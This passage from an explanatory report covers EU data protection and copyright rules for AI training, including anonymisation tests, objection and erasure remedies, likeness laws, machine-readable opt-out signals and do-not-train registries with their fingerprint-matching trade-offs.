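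In July 2026, the EDPB offered a more precise test in a second draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which set three criteria for treating data as safely anonymous. The data must not contain a unique combination of details about one person, nobody should be able to link it to other records about that person, and nobody should be able to infer anything specific and meaningful about them from it. The third criterion matters most for AI models, because prompting a model can draw out new information about an individual.

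The draft compares two models to separate such inferences from general knowledge. Suppose a developer trains one model, A(D), on a dataset D and another, A(D′), on D′, the same dataset without any records about John Smith. If both models support the same conclusion about Smith, the conclusion comes from general patterns, such as what people in his city tend to do. If only A(D) supports it, the model depends on his records and relates to him.

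This comparison is almost the same as the one that defines successful machine unlearning, and it is expensive because it requires training a large model twice to settle a question about one person. The draft also allows tracing how the inference arises or, if neither the comparison nor tracing is possible, showing that general knowledge would have been enough to reach it.

The draft also makes anonymity depend on who holds the data. A model may therefore count as anonymous if a company keeps it behind a well-protected interface, but not if the company publishes the weights, which anyone can then attack. A licence forbidding users to extract personal data would not solve the publisher's problem, because the EDPB does not treat a contractual ban as equivalent to a legal one. A model can also lose its anonymity as extraction methods improve, and the EDPB expects AI agents to make identification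 cheaper.

The consultation page of the EDPB gave 30 October 2026 as the deadline for comments on this draft, so the test may still change.

### Object first, then retrain, then filter

Once a model contains personal data, the controller must decide how to handle a request. The CNIL prefers to deal with objections before collection, and encourages developers to build tools that let people object in advance, much as copyright holders do, or to keep lists of people whose data they will not collect.

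The EDPB's scraping draft describes a similar list, on which people identify themselves and the websites that hold their data so that developers can leave that data out. A developer can offer this safeguard to tip the balance of interests in its favour, but does not have to if its interests already prevail. People also have to know which websites hold their data, so the list is of limited use to the woman whose picture a stranger posted.

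She may get more help from the website. The draft tells developers to exclude sites that clearly oppose scraping, for example through robots.txt or a CAPTCHA, a test to keep out automated visitors. If a platform blocks scraping and tells its users that it does not allow AI training on their data, those users cannot reasonably expect a developer to scrape it, and this counts against the developer when regulators weigh the interests. A website owner's preference signal can therefore also protect people who appear on the site. But the stranger chose where to post the picture, so the woman cannot control whether the site has such a signal.

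Rijo (2026), in *EDPB tells AI developers to avoid sites that block scraping with robots.txt*, reported that comments on this draft would also close on 30 October. No final version appears to have followed.

If the model already exists, the CNIL considers the most effective remedy to be removing the data from the dataset and retraining the model. The developer may handle requests together in a periodic retraining. The GDPR normally gives a controller one month to respond. The controller can extend this by two months if requests are complex or numerous, as long as it tells the person. A developer that cannot retrain within that time can use filters until the next version is ready.

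Retraining a large model for a single request will often be disproportionate. In that case, the developer can filter the output instead, but only if it demonstrates that the filter is effective and that users cannot get around it. The CNIL prefers general rules that stop a system from producing personal data over a blacklist of people who have objected. A blacklist itself needs protection, and it can reveal who is on it because the system's answers about those people change.

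The CNIL, France's data protection authority, gives the example of a public figure who asks a developer to erase their data from a large language model. The model draws on many public sources and properly informs its users about the roles of certain public figures, and retraining it would be very expensive. In this case, the developer may in principle refuse.

The second example concerns a model for insurance companies, trained on real claims. A man who did not object to being in the training data later discovers that certain questions make the model reveal the amount of his settlement. The developer must in principle propose a solution, and it cannot rely on his earlier failure to object. The CNIL does not say that the developer has to retrain the model, so a sufficiently robust filter might be enough.

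The two cases differ in cost and in how much harm the information can do. The falsely accused man's potential harm is closer to the insurance claimant's, because the CNIL specifically mentions false attributions of criminal conduct as a harm that can justify an objection.

This approach is realistic, but it gives developers an incentive to make their models expensive to retrain, or to delete the datasets they would need, because either strengthens their argument for refusing a request. The CNIL limits this advantage by warning that, as unlearning improves, developers may have to grant requests they can refuse today. Pesch goes further and says that removing data from a language model is usually laborious rather than impossible, contrary to what providers claim. But she accepts that a filter may be adequate in some cases, partly because removing one person's data can make it easier to extract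 other people's data from the model.

The EDPB's draft sets stricter requirements for special categories of data, such as health, ethnic origin, political opinions or sexual orientation. The GDPR generally prohibits using such data, but a developer scraping the web will collect some of it by accident. The EDPB borrows a solution from a 2019 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice applied the prohibition to search engine operators within the limits of their responsibilities, powers and capabilities.

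Under this solution, a developer must try to avoid collecting sensitive data and must delete any it finds. It must also delete data that a person's request plausibly indicates is sensitive. If the data later appears in an answer, the developer must act immediately, for example by strengthening its filters. In the longer term, it should also consider unlearning, which could replace filters or retraining if it can eventually guarantee deletion. These duties would help a person whose diagnosis appears in a chatbot's answer, but the draft does not extend them to ordinary personal data such as the woman's picture.

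### What regulators and courts have done

Europe's largest test of the right to object began in April 2025, when Meta announced that it would train its AI on the public posts of adult Facebook and Instagram users in the EU, with legitimate interests as its legal basis. It sent users a link to an objection form and promised to honour all objections. A consumer association from the German state of North Rhine-Westphalia asked the Higher Regional Court in Cologne to stop the training before it began.

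The court refused on 23 May 2025, four days before Meta planned to start training. The court's preliminary assessment was that Meta's legitimate interest outweighed its users' interests, partly because users could object or make their posts private. The objection form thus helped Meta justify training on the posts of users who did not submit it.

Pesch calls the ruling an extreme example of weighing interests based on mere assertions. She argues that the judgment contains so little about the model and its purposes that the judges seem not to have understood that Meta was training Llama, a general-purpose model. Her criticism matters because the court's risk assessment depends on what the model can be used for. Because the case was an application for an urgent injunction, a full hearing could still lead to a different result.

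The form would not have solved the woman's problem. Meta warned it might still process information about people who objected, or who had no account, if they appeared in a picture someone else shared.

Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint about ChatGPT concerns accuracy, so it does not depend on whether a model contains personal data. Even the Hamburg paper accepted that people can demand the correction or erasure of a chatbot's output. The EDPB's scraping draft supports his complaint by applying the accuracy duty to personal data that a finished model produces. Compliance is difficult because developers have no reliable way to prevent invented statements or, according to Pesch, even to detect them. No regulator has yet decided what OpenAI must do in Holmen's case.

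Italy's data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT in March 2023 and lifted the restriction the next month after OpenAI made several changes. These included a form that let people in Europe object to the use of their data for training, even if they had never used ChatGPT. OpenAI also offered to erase inaccurate information.

In December 2024 the same authority announced a €15 million fine against OpenAI. It found, among other things, that OpenAI had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. It also ordered a six-month public information campaign about how ChatGPT works and how people can object. OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it would appeal, so the decision is weak evidence of what the GDPR requires. The temporary restriction affected individuals more directly, because it led to a form they could use.

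### Faces and voices

Data protection law also covers a person's likeness, as long as the person is identifiable. A company that clones a voice from recordings is processing personal data, and the EDPB considers that the resulting model cannot be anonymous. Its draft on scraping gives the example of an organisation that collects voice recordings from the web to build and sell a voice generator. In that example, the organisation cannot rely on legitimate interests unless it takes additional measures to protect the recordings or limit malicious use, even if no one has yet made a fake recording.

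Newer likeness laws mostly apply once somebody publishes a fake. They place duties on the person who shares it and the platform that hosts it, but few on the developer of the model that produced it.

| Law | What triggers it | Duties of publishers and platforms | Duties of model makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TAKE IT DOWN Act (United States, 2025) | Publication of an intimate image without consent, whether real or AI-generated | Publishing it knowingly is a crime; platforms must remove it within 48 hours of a valid request | None to change a model |
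| Danish likeness rules, as proposed in 2025 | Sharing a realistic digital imitation of a person without consent | The person who shared it must stop; platforms must deal with notices under EU law | None to change a model |
| NO FAKES Act (United States, a bill), as introduced in April 2025 | Publication of a realistic digital replica of a person's voice or appearance without permission | Liability for publishers; removal by platforms after notice | Liability for products designed mainly to make unauthorised replicas of particular people |

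The TAKE IT DOWN Act has the clearest procedure. The person shown, or someone acting for them, sends a signed request that identifies the image and states that it was published without consent. The platform must remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces this duty. These rules apply mainly to public services for user-generated content, so they do not cover a developer that only supplies an image model.

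The Act also covers only intimate images. The woman could use it if someone turned her group photograph into a fake nude and posted it, but not if a developer trained on the original or a user placed her in an embarrassing but clothed scene. Removing one fake does not prevent the next, because the model can produce another that is not an identical copy.

Denmark's much broader proposal would amend the country's copyright law so that anyone, famous or not, could object to realistic imitations of their face, body or voice. The protection would last until 50 years after death, with exceptions including satire and parody. It would apply only to making an imitation available to the public, so it would not stop someone from creating one and keeping it private, or from training a model on another person's photographs.

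The NO FAKES bill comes closest to regulating the tools themselves. It would create a federal right over digital replicas of a person's voice and appearance, with exceptions for uses such as news and parody. A service built to imitate one named singer without permission could be liable, but a general-purpose model that can imitate thousands of singers usually would not be, because imitating them is not its main purpose. The bill would also require certain platforms to use digital fingerprints to find further copies of a replica after a valid notice.

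The United Kingdom has no general right over a person's likeness. Performers have rights over recordings of their performances, but a model that imitates a voice without reproducing a recording may not infringe them. A celebrity can sue for passing off if an imitation misleads the public into thinking that they endorsed a product, but most people lack the commercial reputation this claim requires. Performers raised this lack of protection in a letter of 30 November 2026. Under current law, an actor whose voice a company has cloned can still use the UK GDPR, which contains similar rights to object and to erasure. Those rights apply to the company's use of personal data but do not let the actor control every imitation.

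## Machine-readable signals on websites and files

A copyright reservation made online binds a developer only if software can detect it, and under the EDPB's draft guidelines, developers should avoid sites whose operators clearly object to scraping. Both rules depend on preference signals, which are machine-readable statements of the AI uses that someone allows or refuses. These signals can be location-based, covering whatever is at a web address, or asset-based, stored inside a file and moving with it.

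### Signals at an address

Robots.txt is a plain text file at the top level of a website. Each group of lines in it names a crawler and lists the paths that the crawler may or may not fetch. A well-behaved crawler downloads this file first and looks for a group with its own name. If it finds none, it follows the group marked with an asterisk, which applies to all other crawlers. A site owner who wants to keep OpenAI's training crawler away from every page would write:

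```
User-agent: GPTBot
Disallow: /
```

The owner has to name each company's crawlers in robots.txt, because an asterisk, which covers all crawlers, would also turn away ordinary search engines. IPTC's *AI preferences and opt-out signals*, a survey by the news industry's standards body, tracks 63 crawler names, including several each for OpenAI and Anthropic. Some of these crawlers collect training data, while others build a search index or fetch a page because a user asked about it. A September 2024 workshop of the Internet Architecture Board (IAB) found that AI companies had not coordinated their use of robots.txt and treated the file very differently.

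A server can also put a signal in an HTTP header, a hidden line that it sends with a page or image. The art platform DeviantArt introduced two such signals, "noai" and "noimageai", in 2022. No standards body has adopted them.

Publishers developed the TDM Reservation Protocol (TDMRep) in a community group at the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets standards for the web. W3C's *TDM Reservation Protocol* ties the signal to the opt-out in EU copyright law. Setting the signal to 1 means that the rightsholder reserves text and data mining rights, and a second field can link to a policy with licence terms. A site can state this in a file at a fixed address or in the code of each page. Because crawlers rarely reach ebooks, book publishers mainly opt out through metadata inside EPUB and PDF files, as Le Meur explained to the TDMRep group in March 2026.

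The company Spawning created ai.txt as a separate file for AI permissions. *Stakeholder's consultation and call for expression of interest* (2026), the think tank Open Future's answers to a European Commission survey, reports that nobody appears to maintain ai.txt any more and that Spawning's tools for it are no longer public. According to Rijo, the EDPB's draft still treats the file as a reason to avoid a site.

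Only someone who controls a website can place these signals on it, so the illustrator cannot use any of them on the twenty sites that show her drawings.

### Signals inside a file

But she can mark the drawings themselves before she sends them out. Picture agencies have long stored captions and credits in IPTC metadata, a set of text fields inside an image file. IPTC's *The IETF AI Preferences Design Team workshop* recounts that in 2023 IPTC and the PLUS Coalition defined a vocabulary for data mining, so that owners can state in one of these fields whether they permit it.

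The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) designed a more elaborate record, called a manifest, of a file's origin and edits. A cryptographic signature makes tampering with the manifest detectable. The Creator Assertions Working Group (CAWG) added a statement that can grant or refuse permission for AI training and data mining. The signature identifies the signer but does not prove that the signer owns the copyright.

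A crawler has to download a file before it can read an opt-out in the file's metadata. By then the developer has a copy, and respecting the opt-out means deleting that copy or keeping it out of the dataset. A crawler can read an opt-out in robots.txt before it fetches anything else from the site.

| Signal | Who can set it | What a crawler reads | How the signal gets lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| robots.txt | Whoever runs the website | One text file for the whole site | Somebody copies the work to another site |
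| HTTP header | Whoever runs the server | A line sent with each page or file | Somebody saves the file and posts it elsewhere |
| TDMRep | Whoever runs the website, or the publisher of an ebook | A file at a fixed address, the page's code or the ebook's metadata | Copying to another site; removal of the ebook's metadata |
| ai.txt | Whoever runs the website | One text file for the whole site | Copying to another site |
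| C2PA with a CAWG statement | Whoever signs the file | A signed record inside the file | A platform strips the metadata; somebody takes a screenshot |
| IPTC metadata | Anyone who can edit the file | A field inside the file | The same, and anyone can change the field |

Re-hosting a file defeats every purely location-based signal. Metadata can survive re-hosting, but many platforms strip it when they compress an upload, so the illustrator's marked file may lose its mark on the first social network she posts it to. Neither type of signal covers copies that a crawler collected before the signal existed. The woman in the group photograph cannot use either type, because the stranger controls both the file and the page.

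### A common vocabulary

The signals also differ in meaning. The web infrastructure company Cloudflare lets sites answer yes or no to three uses: search, AI input and AI training. Another system, Really Simple Licensing, extends that list and places everything under a broad category of automated processing, according to Wolters Kluwer's *LAION Round 2*. A developer that wants to respect all the signals has to work out how each one translates into the others.

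The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops the internet's technical standards, set up a working group called AI Preferences nearly two years ago to define shared terms. One of its two main drafts covers the vocabulary, and the other explains how to attach preferences to content, for example in robots.txt. Version 08 of the vocabulary, Keller and Thomson (2026), *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences*, dates from September 2026 and has three categories:

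- **train-ai** means using an item to modify the learned parameters of a generative AI model.
- **ai-use** means giving an item to a generative model as input when the user did not supply it directly. This covers retrieval.
- **search** means using an item in an application whose main purpose is to select items and send people to them. Results must link to the original, any excerpts must help users judge whether the result is relevant, and generated summaries do not count as search.

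For each category, the person or organisation making the statement can allow the use, disallow it or leave it out. Software that reads the statement then assigns one of three values: allowed, disallowed or unknown. Suppose a site publishes this line:

`train-ai=n, search=y`

The software splits the line at the comma into two pairs and looks up each category. It finds "n" for train-ai, so training is disallowed, and "y" for search, so search is allowed. It finds nothing for ai-use, so that preference is unknown. Keller and Thomson take no position on how a developer should treat an unknown preference, so a chatbot company could decide for itself whether to retrieve the page.

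Small mistakes can invalidate an objection. If the owner types "Train-AI=n" with capital letters, the software cannot parse the line, and all three preferences become unknown. Putting the "n" in quotation marks makes that preference unknown too. If a category appears twice, only the last entry counts. None of these mistakes triggers an error message, so the owner may believe they have refused training when the software has registered no preference.

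The sample line also permits some training, because the search category overrides the other two. A search company may train models on the site's pages if it uses the models and their output only for search results of the permitted kind. IETF's *AIPREF April 2026 Meeting Minutes* (2026) records one participant's warning that search providers could use this permission as a cover for training broader models. The draft limits the permission to search, but a site owner could not easily tell whether a company had kept to that limit.

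The definition of training has also changed. In a poll at the April meeting, participants strongly preferred a definition covering AI models in general. Some feared a "bait-and-switch" in which a company trains a model for another purpose and later uses it to generate content. Others worried that a broad definition would cover harmless tools such as spam filters. Version 08 covers only generative models and excludes any model used only for non-generative tasks, even if it could generate content. A classifier that a company later turns into an image generator would therefore arguably fall under the category only after the training had finished.

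Retrieval has caused the longest argument. Publishers at the April meeting said that crawling for chatbot answers was replacing search traffic, and complained that garbled output, such as "Frankenstein recipes", damaged their brands. Another participant objected that controlling what people do with published information conflicts with the basic bargain of the open web. The group has not decided whether a user who pastes a link into a chatbot has "directly" supplied the page. If so, a user could get around a site's refusal by pasting in the link.

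### When statements conflict

A drawing can carry several statements at once. For example, the website of the illustrator's gallery might allow training and search, while the metadata in her file disallows training and does not mention search. Keller and Thomson propose a rule for each category of use. If any statement disallows the use, it is disallowed. Otherwise, if any statement allows it, it is allowed. If no statement mentions it, the preference is unknown. A developer that follows the rule may therefore use the drawing for search but not for training, and has no guidance on retrieval, which neither statement mentions.

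The rule favours people who object, which helps the illustrator if a gallery is careless. It also lets anyone who can attach a refusal restrict a work's use, even if they have no rights in it, because many signals carry no proof of origin. A line in robots.txt, for example, shows only which server it came from. A contract can override the result, so a company that has bought a licence can ignore a general refusal on the seller's website.

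The rule applies only to statements that the developer has received and linked to the same item. If another site hosts a copy of the drawing with its metadata removed and allows training, the crawler finds only the permission. To apply the illustrator's objection to that copy, the developer would have to recognise the picture itself, which is what registries and fingerprints are for.

Keller and Thomson also propose that a developer distributing a model should have to pass on the preferences attached to its training data or state which uses of the model are consistent with them. The second option seems more practical for a model trained on billions of items. For example, a model trained under a permission for search could come with a notice limiting it to search. People who download an open-weight model would learn of the limits from the notice, but they could still ignore it. The working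 group has not decided whether to keep this proposal.

The whole vocabulary is provisional. According to a note at the start of the draft, its contents do not reflect the group's consensus, and the draft expires on 18 March 2027 unless a new version replaces it. IETF's *Session Summary* (2026) reports that an earlier attempt to finalise the text failed, but this account of a March meeting is AI-generated and the group does not treat it as authoritative.

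Even a finished standard would not oblige anyone to comply. Keller and Thomson write that their specification does not ensure that recipients follow preferences, and that "preferences are not a security mechanism".

### Four companies take a shortcut

On 30 October 2026, before the IETF group had finished, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic backed a simpler signal for training alone. It comes from a draft by Anthropic's Kevin Kelley. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, uses the existing grammar of robots.txt but puts the name of a purpose where the name of a crawler would normally go. Sasson (2026), in *Google, Microsoft and OpenAI will honour one AI training opt-out*, reproduces this example:

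```
User-Agent: __usage_ai-training
Disallow: /
Allow: /press-kit/
```

In the second line, the owner refuses training on the whole site. A file in the press kit matches both the second and third lines, and in robots.txt the longer match takes precedence, so the owner permits training on that file. Crawlers can already parse this grammar, but Google's software discards lines it does not recognise. The owner also no longer has to list every participating company.

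But existing objections do not carry over to the new signal. A group marked with an asterisk never matches the new name, so a site that already disallows every crawler has not expressed the shared training preference. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Microsoft will stop treating two older tags, NoArchive and NoCache, as AI opt-outs on 1 March 2027. Owners who rely on those tags will lose their opt-out at Microsoft unless they switch to the new signal.

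The signal's scope also varies by company. At Google it will cover both training and grounding in Gemini, which means using web pages to support an answer. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes a voluntary effort that concerns training generative foundation models. The company aims to implement it "in the coming months" alongside its existing crawler controls. None of the companies honoured the signal when they announced it.

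Cooper (2026) notes in *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* that the proposal is one person's submission and has no official status at the IETF, where anyone can file a draft. She expects this may hardly matter if the largest AI and search companies all support the proposal by 2027, as they have promised. Her main criticism is that the signal has no setting for search. Google and Microsoft, which together control almost the entire search market, could have offered owners a simple way to allow search and refuse training. Without one, publishers are left with the same fear as in the argument over Google's crawlers, that they could lose readers by refusing AI.

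Members of the IETF group have increasingly raised competition law in discussions. In a message to the group on 25 November, *Handling antitrust / competition law concerns*, Nottingham (2026) announced that the chairs would treat sustained arguments on the subject as out of scope and disruptive, and directed such concerns to the IETF's lawyers. This may help the engineers finish, but it leaves the question of market power to regulators.

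### The Commission's search for an agreed list

The EU's Code of Practice covers robots.txt, any later version of it that the IETF shows to be workable, and other widely used protocols generally agreed on through an EU process. The European Commission began that process with a survey that ran from 1 December 2025 to 23 January 2026. It planned to follow this with an information session, two workshops and a final list.

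The survey asked about seven candidates. TDMRep and ai.txt are location-based, while the C2PA statements and JPEG Trust, a related project for images, put the signal inside a file. The other three, Spawning's Do Not Train registry, TDM·AI and the Open Rights Data Exchange, rely on central records or fingerprints.

Technology companies rejected all seven. *TDM opt-out solutions* (2026), a paper by the German digital industry association Bitkom, argues that ai.txt adds nothing to robots.txt, that TDMRep offers only a blanket yes or no, and that file metadata is easy to strip and soon goes out of date. It also warns that signing files could force creators to link their identity to their work. The Disruptive Competition Project's technology policy blog post *Copyright & AI* adds that such identity data could endanger journalists and dissidents. The project wants the EU to support the IETF's work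 on improving robots.txt instead.

The blog post also describes a conflict where a site reserves its rights through TDMRep but allows OpenAI's GPTBot in robots.txt. This looks solvable because the IETF group distinguishes permission to fetch a page from permission to use it. If a developer read both signals as statements about training, the group's combining rule would give priority to the refusal.

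Rightsholders want more protocols on the list. CEPIC, an association of picture agencies, asked the Commission to recognise IPTC metadata, which was not among the seven candidates, and not to treat it as a secondary standard. CEPIC argues that the metadata has carried rights information with pictures for more than 20 years and complements robots.txt.

Open Future takes a position between the two camps. It considers the C2PA statements mature and useful for media that passes through managed channels, but insufficient on their own because platforms remove them. It credits TDMRep with a clear legal basis but finds the options it offers too coarse. Paul Keller, who filled out Open Future's response, also co-edits the competing IETF vocabulary.

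The technology firms are right that metadata often disappears, although platforms could choose to preserve it. Their argument about low adoption is weaker. The Code does not require developers to read a signal that few rightsholders use, but rightsholders have little reason to add one that crawlers ignore. Waiting for wide adoption could therefore keep every new signal off the list.

The first workshop took place on 2 June 2026. The Disruptive Competition Project says participants disagreed so strongly that the Commission delayed the second. It also complains that the Commission excluded technology trade associations. The Commission's list of eligible groups has no category for them, but the Commission automatically invited every AI company that signed the Code.

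In July 2026, the European Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026) described the process as still under way. No final list appears to have followed. For now, robots.txt is the only protocol the Code names, and smaller rightsholders who rely on anything else have to argue case by case that their signal counts.

### Who uses the signals

In IPTC's survey of about 500 news publishers, about half blocked at least one AI crawler through robots.txt. Only nine had a site-wide TDMRep file, three had ai.txt and two used Really Simple Licensing. Eight of the nine with a TDMRep file also blocked an AI crawler in robots.txt, so they seem to use TDMRep alongside robots.txt rather than instead of it. These numbers fit Bitkom's estimate that under 3% use TDMRep. Bitkom also estimates that fewer than 50 images have a signed C2PA mining statement.

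| Crawler | Operator | Share of publishers blocking it |
|---|---|---|
| CCBot | Common Crawl, a public web archive | 41.3% |
| GPTBot | OpenAI, for training | 38.1% |
| ClaudeBot | Anthropic | 37.5% |
| Google-Extended | Google's AI setting | 29.9% |
| OAI-SearchBot | OpenAI, for search | 20.0% |
| DeepSeekBot | DeepSeek | 13.4% |
| Grok | xAI | 6.3% |
| bingbot | Microsoft's search crawler | 1.2% |

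Almost twice as many publishers blocked OpenAI's training crawler as its search crawler, which suggests that many want to stay visible in search while refusing training. The low figure for Grok probably doesn't mean that publishers are more willing to supply xAI, because lists of crawler names go out of date and a rule that blocks GPTBot doesn't cover crawlers missing from the list. Coverage is uneven even for the two best-known crawlers, as 14% of the sites that blocked GPTBot did not block ClaudeBot.

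News publishers opt out far more often than website owners in general. In every national domain that Lawenda crawled, fewer than 4% of website owners had published an opt-out. Most individual creators lack the lawyers and technical staff that publishers have.

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Enze Liu, Elisa Luo and colleagues, 2025) includes a survey of 203 professional artists. The artists showed strong demand for tools to keep AI crawlers away, but most had never heard of robots.txt. Many artists also publish their portfolios through website-building services that do not let them edit the file. These artists can refuse crawlers only if the service offers a setting for it and they know the setting exists.

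## Do-not-train registries and how works are matched

A do-not-train registry is a central list of works or people that developers can check before training. The objection is recorded in the list instead of on a website or inside a file, so a registry can help people whom robots.txt leaves out, such as artists who cannot edit a site's robots.txt. The illustrator would register a drawing once, and a developer that checks the list could recognise the drawing on all twenty sites. Whether this works depends on whether the developer checks the list and how it compares its files with the entries.

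### From enrolment to deletion

The illustrator first creates an account and enters her drawings. Wolters Kluwer's article *TDM registry* describes a registry that the European Commission is considering, with a web form for individual creators and a bulk upload for large catalogues.

The operator must then decide how much proof of ownership to demand. According to Bitkom, Spawning, the company behind the best-known registry for images, checks so little that anyone could register somebody else's work. An identity check would not solve this, because it doesn't show whether the person registering a drawing made it. Asking for sketches or contracts would deter false claims, but also honest artists who kept neither. Even a careful operator will face rival claims to the same work, and somebody has to settle them.

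Each registry entry links a preference about training to something that identifies the work or person. This can be a web address, an identifier such as a book's ISBN, a fingerprint computed from the content, or a name or face. The entry also needs a date, because opting out does not make earlier copying unlawful.

A developer can query the registry item by item or download the whole list. Bitkom objects that item-by-item lookups cause delays and don't scale to the web. At 1,000 lookups a second, checking 5 billion images would take about 58 days. Downloading the list avoids the wait but gives every developer a copy of it.

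Finally, the developer deletes the matching items from its dataset. It should record when it checked, which version of the list it used and what it removed, because otherwise it will have little evidence that it complied.

### Four ways to match a file

Matching by web address is the simplest method. Many image datasets are lists of links with captions, so software can remove a registered link without opening the picture. But this misses copies of the picture at other addresses, and if the site's owner puts a different picture at the registered address, the developer will exclude the wrong image.

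An exact hash is a short code computed from all the bytes in a file. Identical files have the same hash, whatever their names or locations. Changing a single pixel produces a completely different hash, so a registry that uses exact hashes can't match an illustrator's original file to a copy that a social network has compressed.

A perceptual fingerprint depends on what a picture looks like. One simple version shrinks the picture to a grey grid nine pixels wide and eight high, then compares each pixel with its neighbour on the right. It writes 1 if the left pixel is brighter and 0 if not, which gives eight digits for each of the eight rows, or 64 digits. Compression rarely changes which of two neighbours is brighter, so a compressed copy might differ from the original in three digits, while two unrelated pictures differ in about 32 on average. The developer picks a threshold, say eight digits,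 and treats any picture that differs by that many or fewer as a copy. Mirroring the picture reverses the comparisons, so this version fails to match mirrored copies.

Learned similarity uses a neural network, rather than a fixed procedure, to turn each picture into a long list of numbers. Engineers train the network so that altered copies of a picture get similar lists. This method can match a drawing to a heavily cropped copy or to a photograph of a gallery wall where it hangs, but it may also match the drawing to another artist's drawing of the same subject.

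| Method | Identical copy on another site | Resized or compressed copy | Heavily cropped or mirrored copy | Typical false match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Address | Missed | Missed, unless at the registered address | Missed, unless at the registered address | A new picture at the old address |
| Exact hash | Found | Missed | Missed | Almost none |
| Perceptual fingerprint | Found | Usually found | Often missed | A picture with a similar layout |
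| Learned similarity | Found | Found | Usually found | A different work with the same subject or style |

The International Standard Content Code (ISCC), an ISO standard since 2024, combines several of these methods. Anyone can compute an ISCC with free software, whereas an agency has to assign an ISBN. The code has up to five parts:

- The **meta-code** comes from descriptive information such as the title, where it exists.
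- The **semantic-code** is meant to capture similarity of meaning.
- The **content-code** is the perceptual fingerprint.
- The **data-code** comes from the raw bytes of the file.
- The **instance-code** is an exact check on the file's integrity.

Suppose a developer finds a compressed copy of the illustrator's drawing. The instance-code will differ from the one she registered, but the content-code should be the same or nearly so, so the developer can conclude that it has the same picture in a different file. The ISCC leads the developer to the registry entry, which records her objection. Because the objection is not in the code itself, the illustrator can change it at any time without touching the copies. She can also compute the code in her browser, so she does not have to upload the drawing to someone else's server.

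Wolters Kluwer's article says such fingerprints survive format changes, compression, cropping and minor edits. It also calls them unique, which is too strong, since a method that tolerates small differences will sometimes give two similar pictures the same code. Bitkom calls the ISCC outdated and prone to such collisions, and argues that nobody has properly defined how close two codes must be to count as a match. Neither source gives test results, so it is hard to say how often the ISCC fails on real web data.

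### How small error rates add up

Even a good matcher will probably miss something when a work has many copies. Suppose it catches each copy independently with probability 0.95, and the illustrator's drawing has 20 copies in the dataset. The chance that it catches all 20 is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that it misses at least one is about 64%. To bring that down to 5%, the matcher would have to catch each copy with probability of about 0.997.

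This calculation assumes the misses are independent. If several sites cropped the drawing in the same way, the matcher might miss all of those copies, and the chance of at least one miss would be lower than 64%. Catching 19 copies out of 20 is still useful, because models are more likely to memorise material that appears many times. But training on even one missed copy would violate an illustrator's request that developers not learn from her drawing at all.

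The number of false matches grows with the size of the dataset. If a developer checks 5 billion images and the matcher wrongly flags one in a million, the developer will drop about 5,000 images that nobody registered.

One in a million is a demanding target, because every new entry in the registry adds another chance of a false match. If the 64-digit codes of unrelated pictures were random, two of them would differ in eight digits or fewer about once in 3.6 billion comparisons. Checking 5 billion images against a million registered drawings would then produce about 1.4 million false matches. Real pictures would probably produce more, since many have similar layouts, such as a product on a white background. Longer codes or a slower second check on each candidate would reduce the number. A stricter threshold would also reduce it, but would miss more true copies.

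False matches like these do little damage to training, although Bitkom cites them as an argument against fingerprints. Losing 1.4 million images out of 5 billion removes less than 0.03% of the dataset, which a developer would hardly notice. False matches mainly harm creators who want to be included, for instance because a licence pays them for each image used. Missed copies are the more serious problem for those who object, so a registry meant to protect them should set a threshold that accepts looser matches.

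### Registries that developers can ignore

Spawning's Do Not Train Registry developed around Have I Been Trained, a website where people could search for their pictures in AI datasets and mark them as off limits. In early 2024, Spawning's *In the EU, Opt-outs Are the Way Forward* announced that Stability AI had removed registered images from the training data of two image models, Stable Diffusion 3 and Stable Cascade. It also named Hugging Face, which hosts models and datasets, as a partner that respected opt-outs.

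Stability's decision shows that a large developer can build a registry into its training process. The evidence comes from Spawning, which had worked with Stability on the removal, and its announcement does not give the number of images removed. Spawning predicted that other big developers would follow. It also claimed that its registry met the opt-out requirements of every EU country. The registry is one of seven candidates for the Commission's list of protocols, but the Commission has not yet recognised it.

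The registry has since deteriorated. *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, a profile in an online catalogue of data-licensing projects, described the public site as under maintenance in spring 2026. Bitkom cites downtime as a reason not to rely on a central list. When a registry is offline, developers have to delay their work or go ahead without checking. Artists who registered years ago may not know that their entries have stopped working.

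Music has an advantage over pictures because the industry already numbers its recordings and videos. An International Standard Recording Code (ISRC) permanently identifies one sound recording or music video, as Music Business Worldwide's *SoundExchange and IFPI introduce automatic ISRC assignment for individual recordings* explains. In September 2024 SoundExchange, an American organisation that collects recording royalties, announced that it would build an AI registry on its ISRC database. Participation would be voluntary, and developers could look up a recording before using it. *SoundExchange Launches Global AI Sound-Recording Registry*, an October 2025 post by PTN Insider Report on a musicians' forum, lists three statuses: "Reserved", "Contact RO" (ask the rights owner for a licence) and "Not Indicated", the default.

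SoundExchange had planned to open the registry in early 2025, but in October of that year the forum post still described how musicians could prepare for the opening, and it is unclear whether the registry is now in use. A song copied from a video usually arrives without its ISRC, so the developer would need an audio fingerprint to identify the recording. The ISRC also covers only the recording, so it does not help a songwriter whose song other people have performed.

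RSL Media's Human Consent Registry covers people, so it could in principle serve the woman in the photograph. The actor Cate Blanchett, who co-founded the non-profit RSL Media, launched the registry at the European Parliament in June 2026. It is free and open to people in the United States and the EU, according to Gizmodo's *Cate Blanchett launches human consent registry to help protect your likeness*. A person verifies their identity, receives a Human Consent ID and chooses one of three settings for AI uses of their name, face, voice or movement: allowed, allowed with terms, or prohibited. RSL Media plans to add entries for creative works, characters and trademarks, according to the Nelson Meers Foundation.

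RSL Media expects AI systems and platforms to check the registry before they use protected material. They are not obliged to, and Heise's *Hollywood heavyweights support new rights standard for AI systems* describes the underlying standard as a technical project that is not legally binding. No major AI developer appears to have promised to follow it. An entry could still be useful as evidence, because a company that checked the registry and used a person's voice anyway could hardly claim it did not know the person had objected.

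### The Commission's feasibility study

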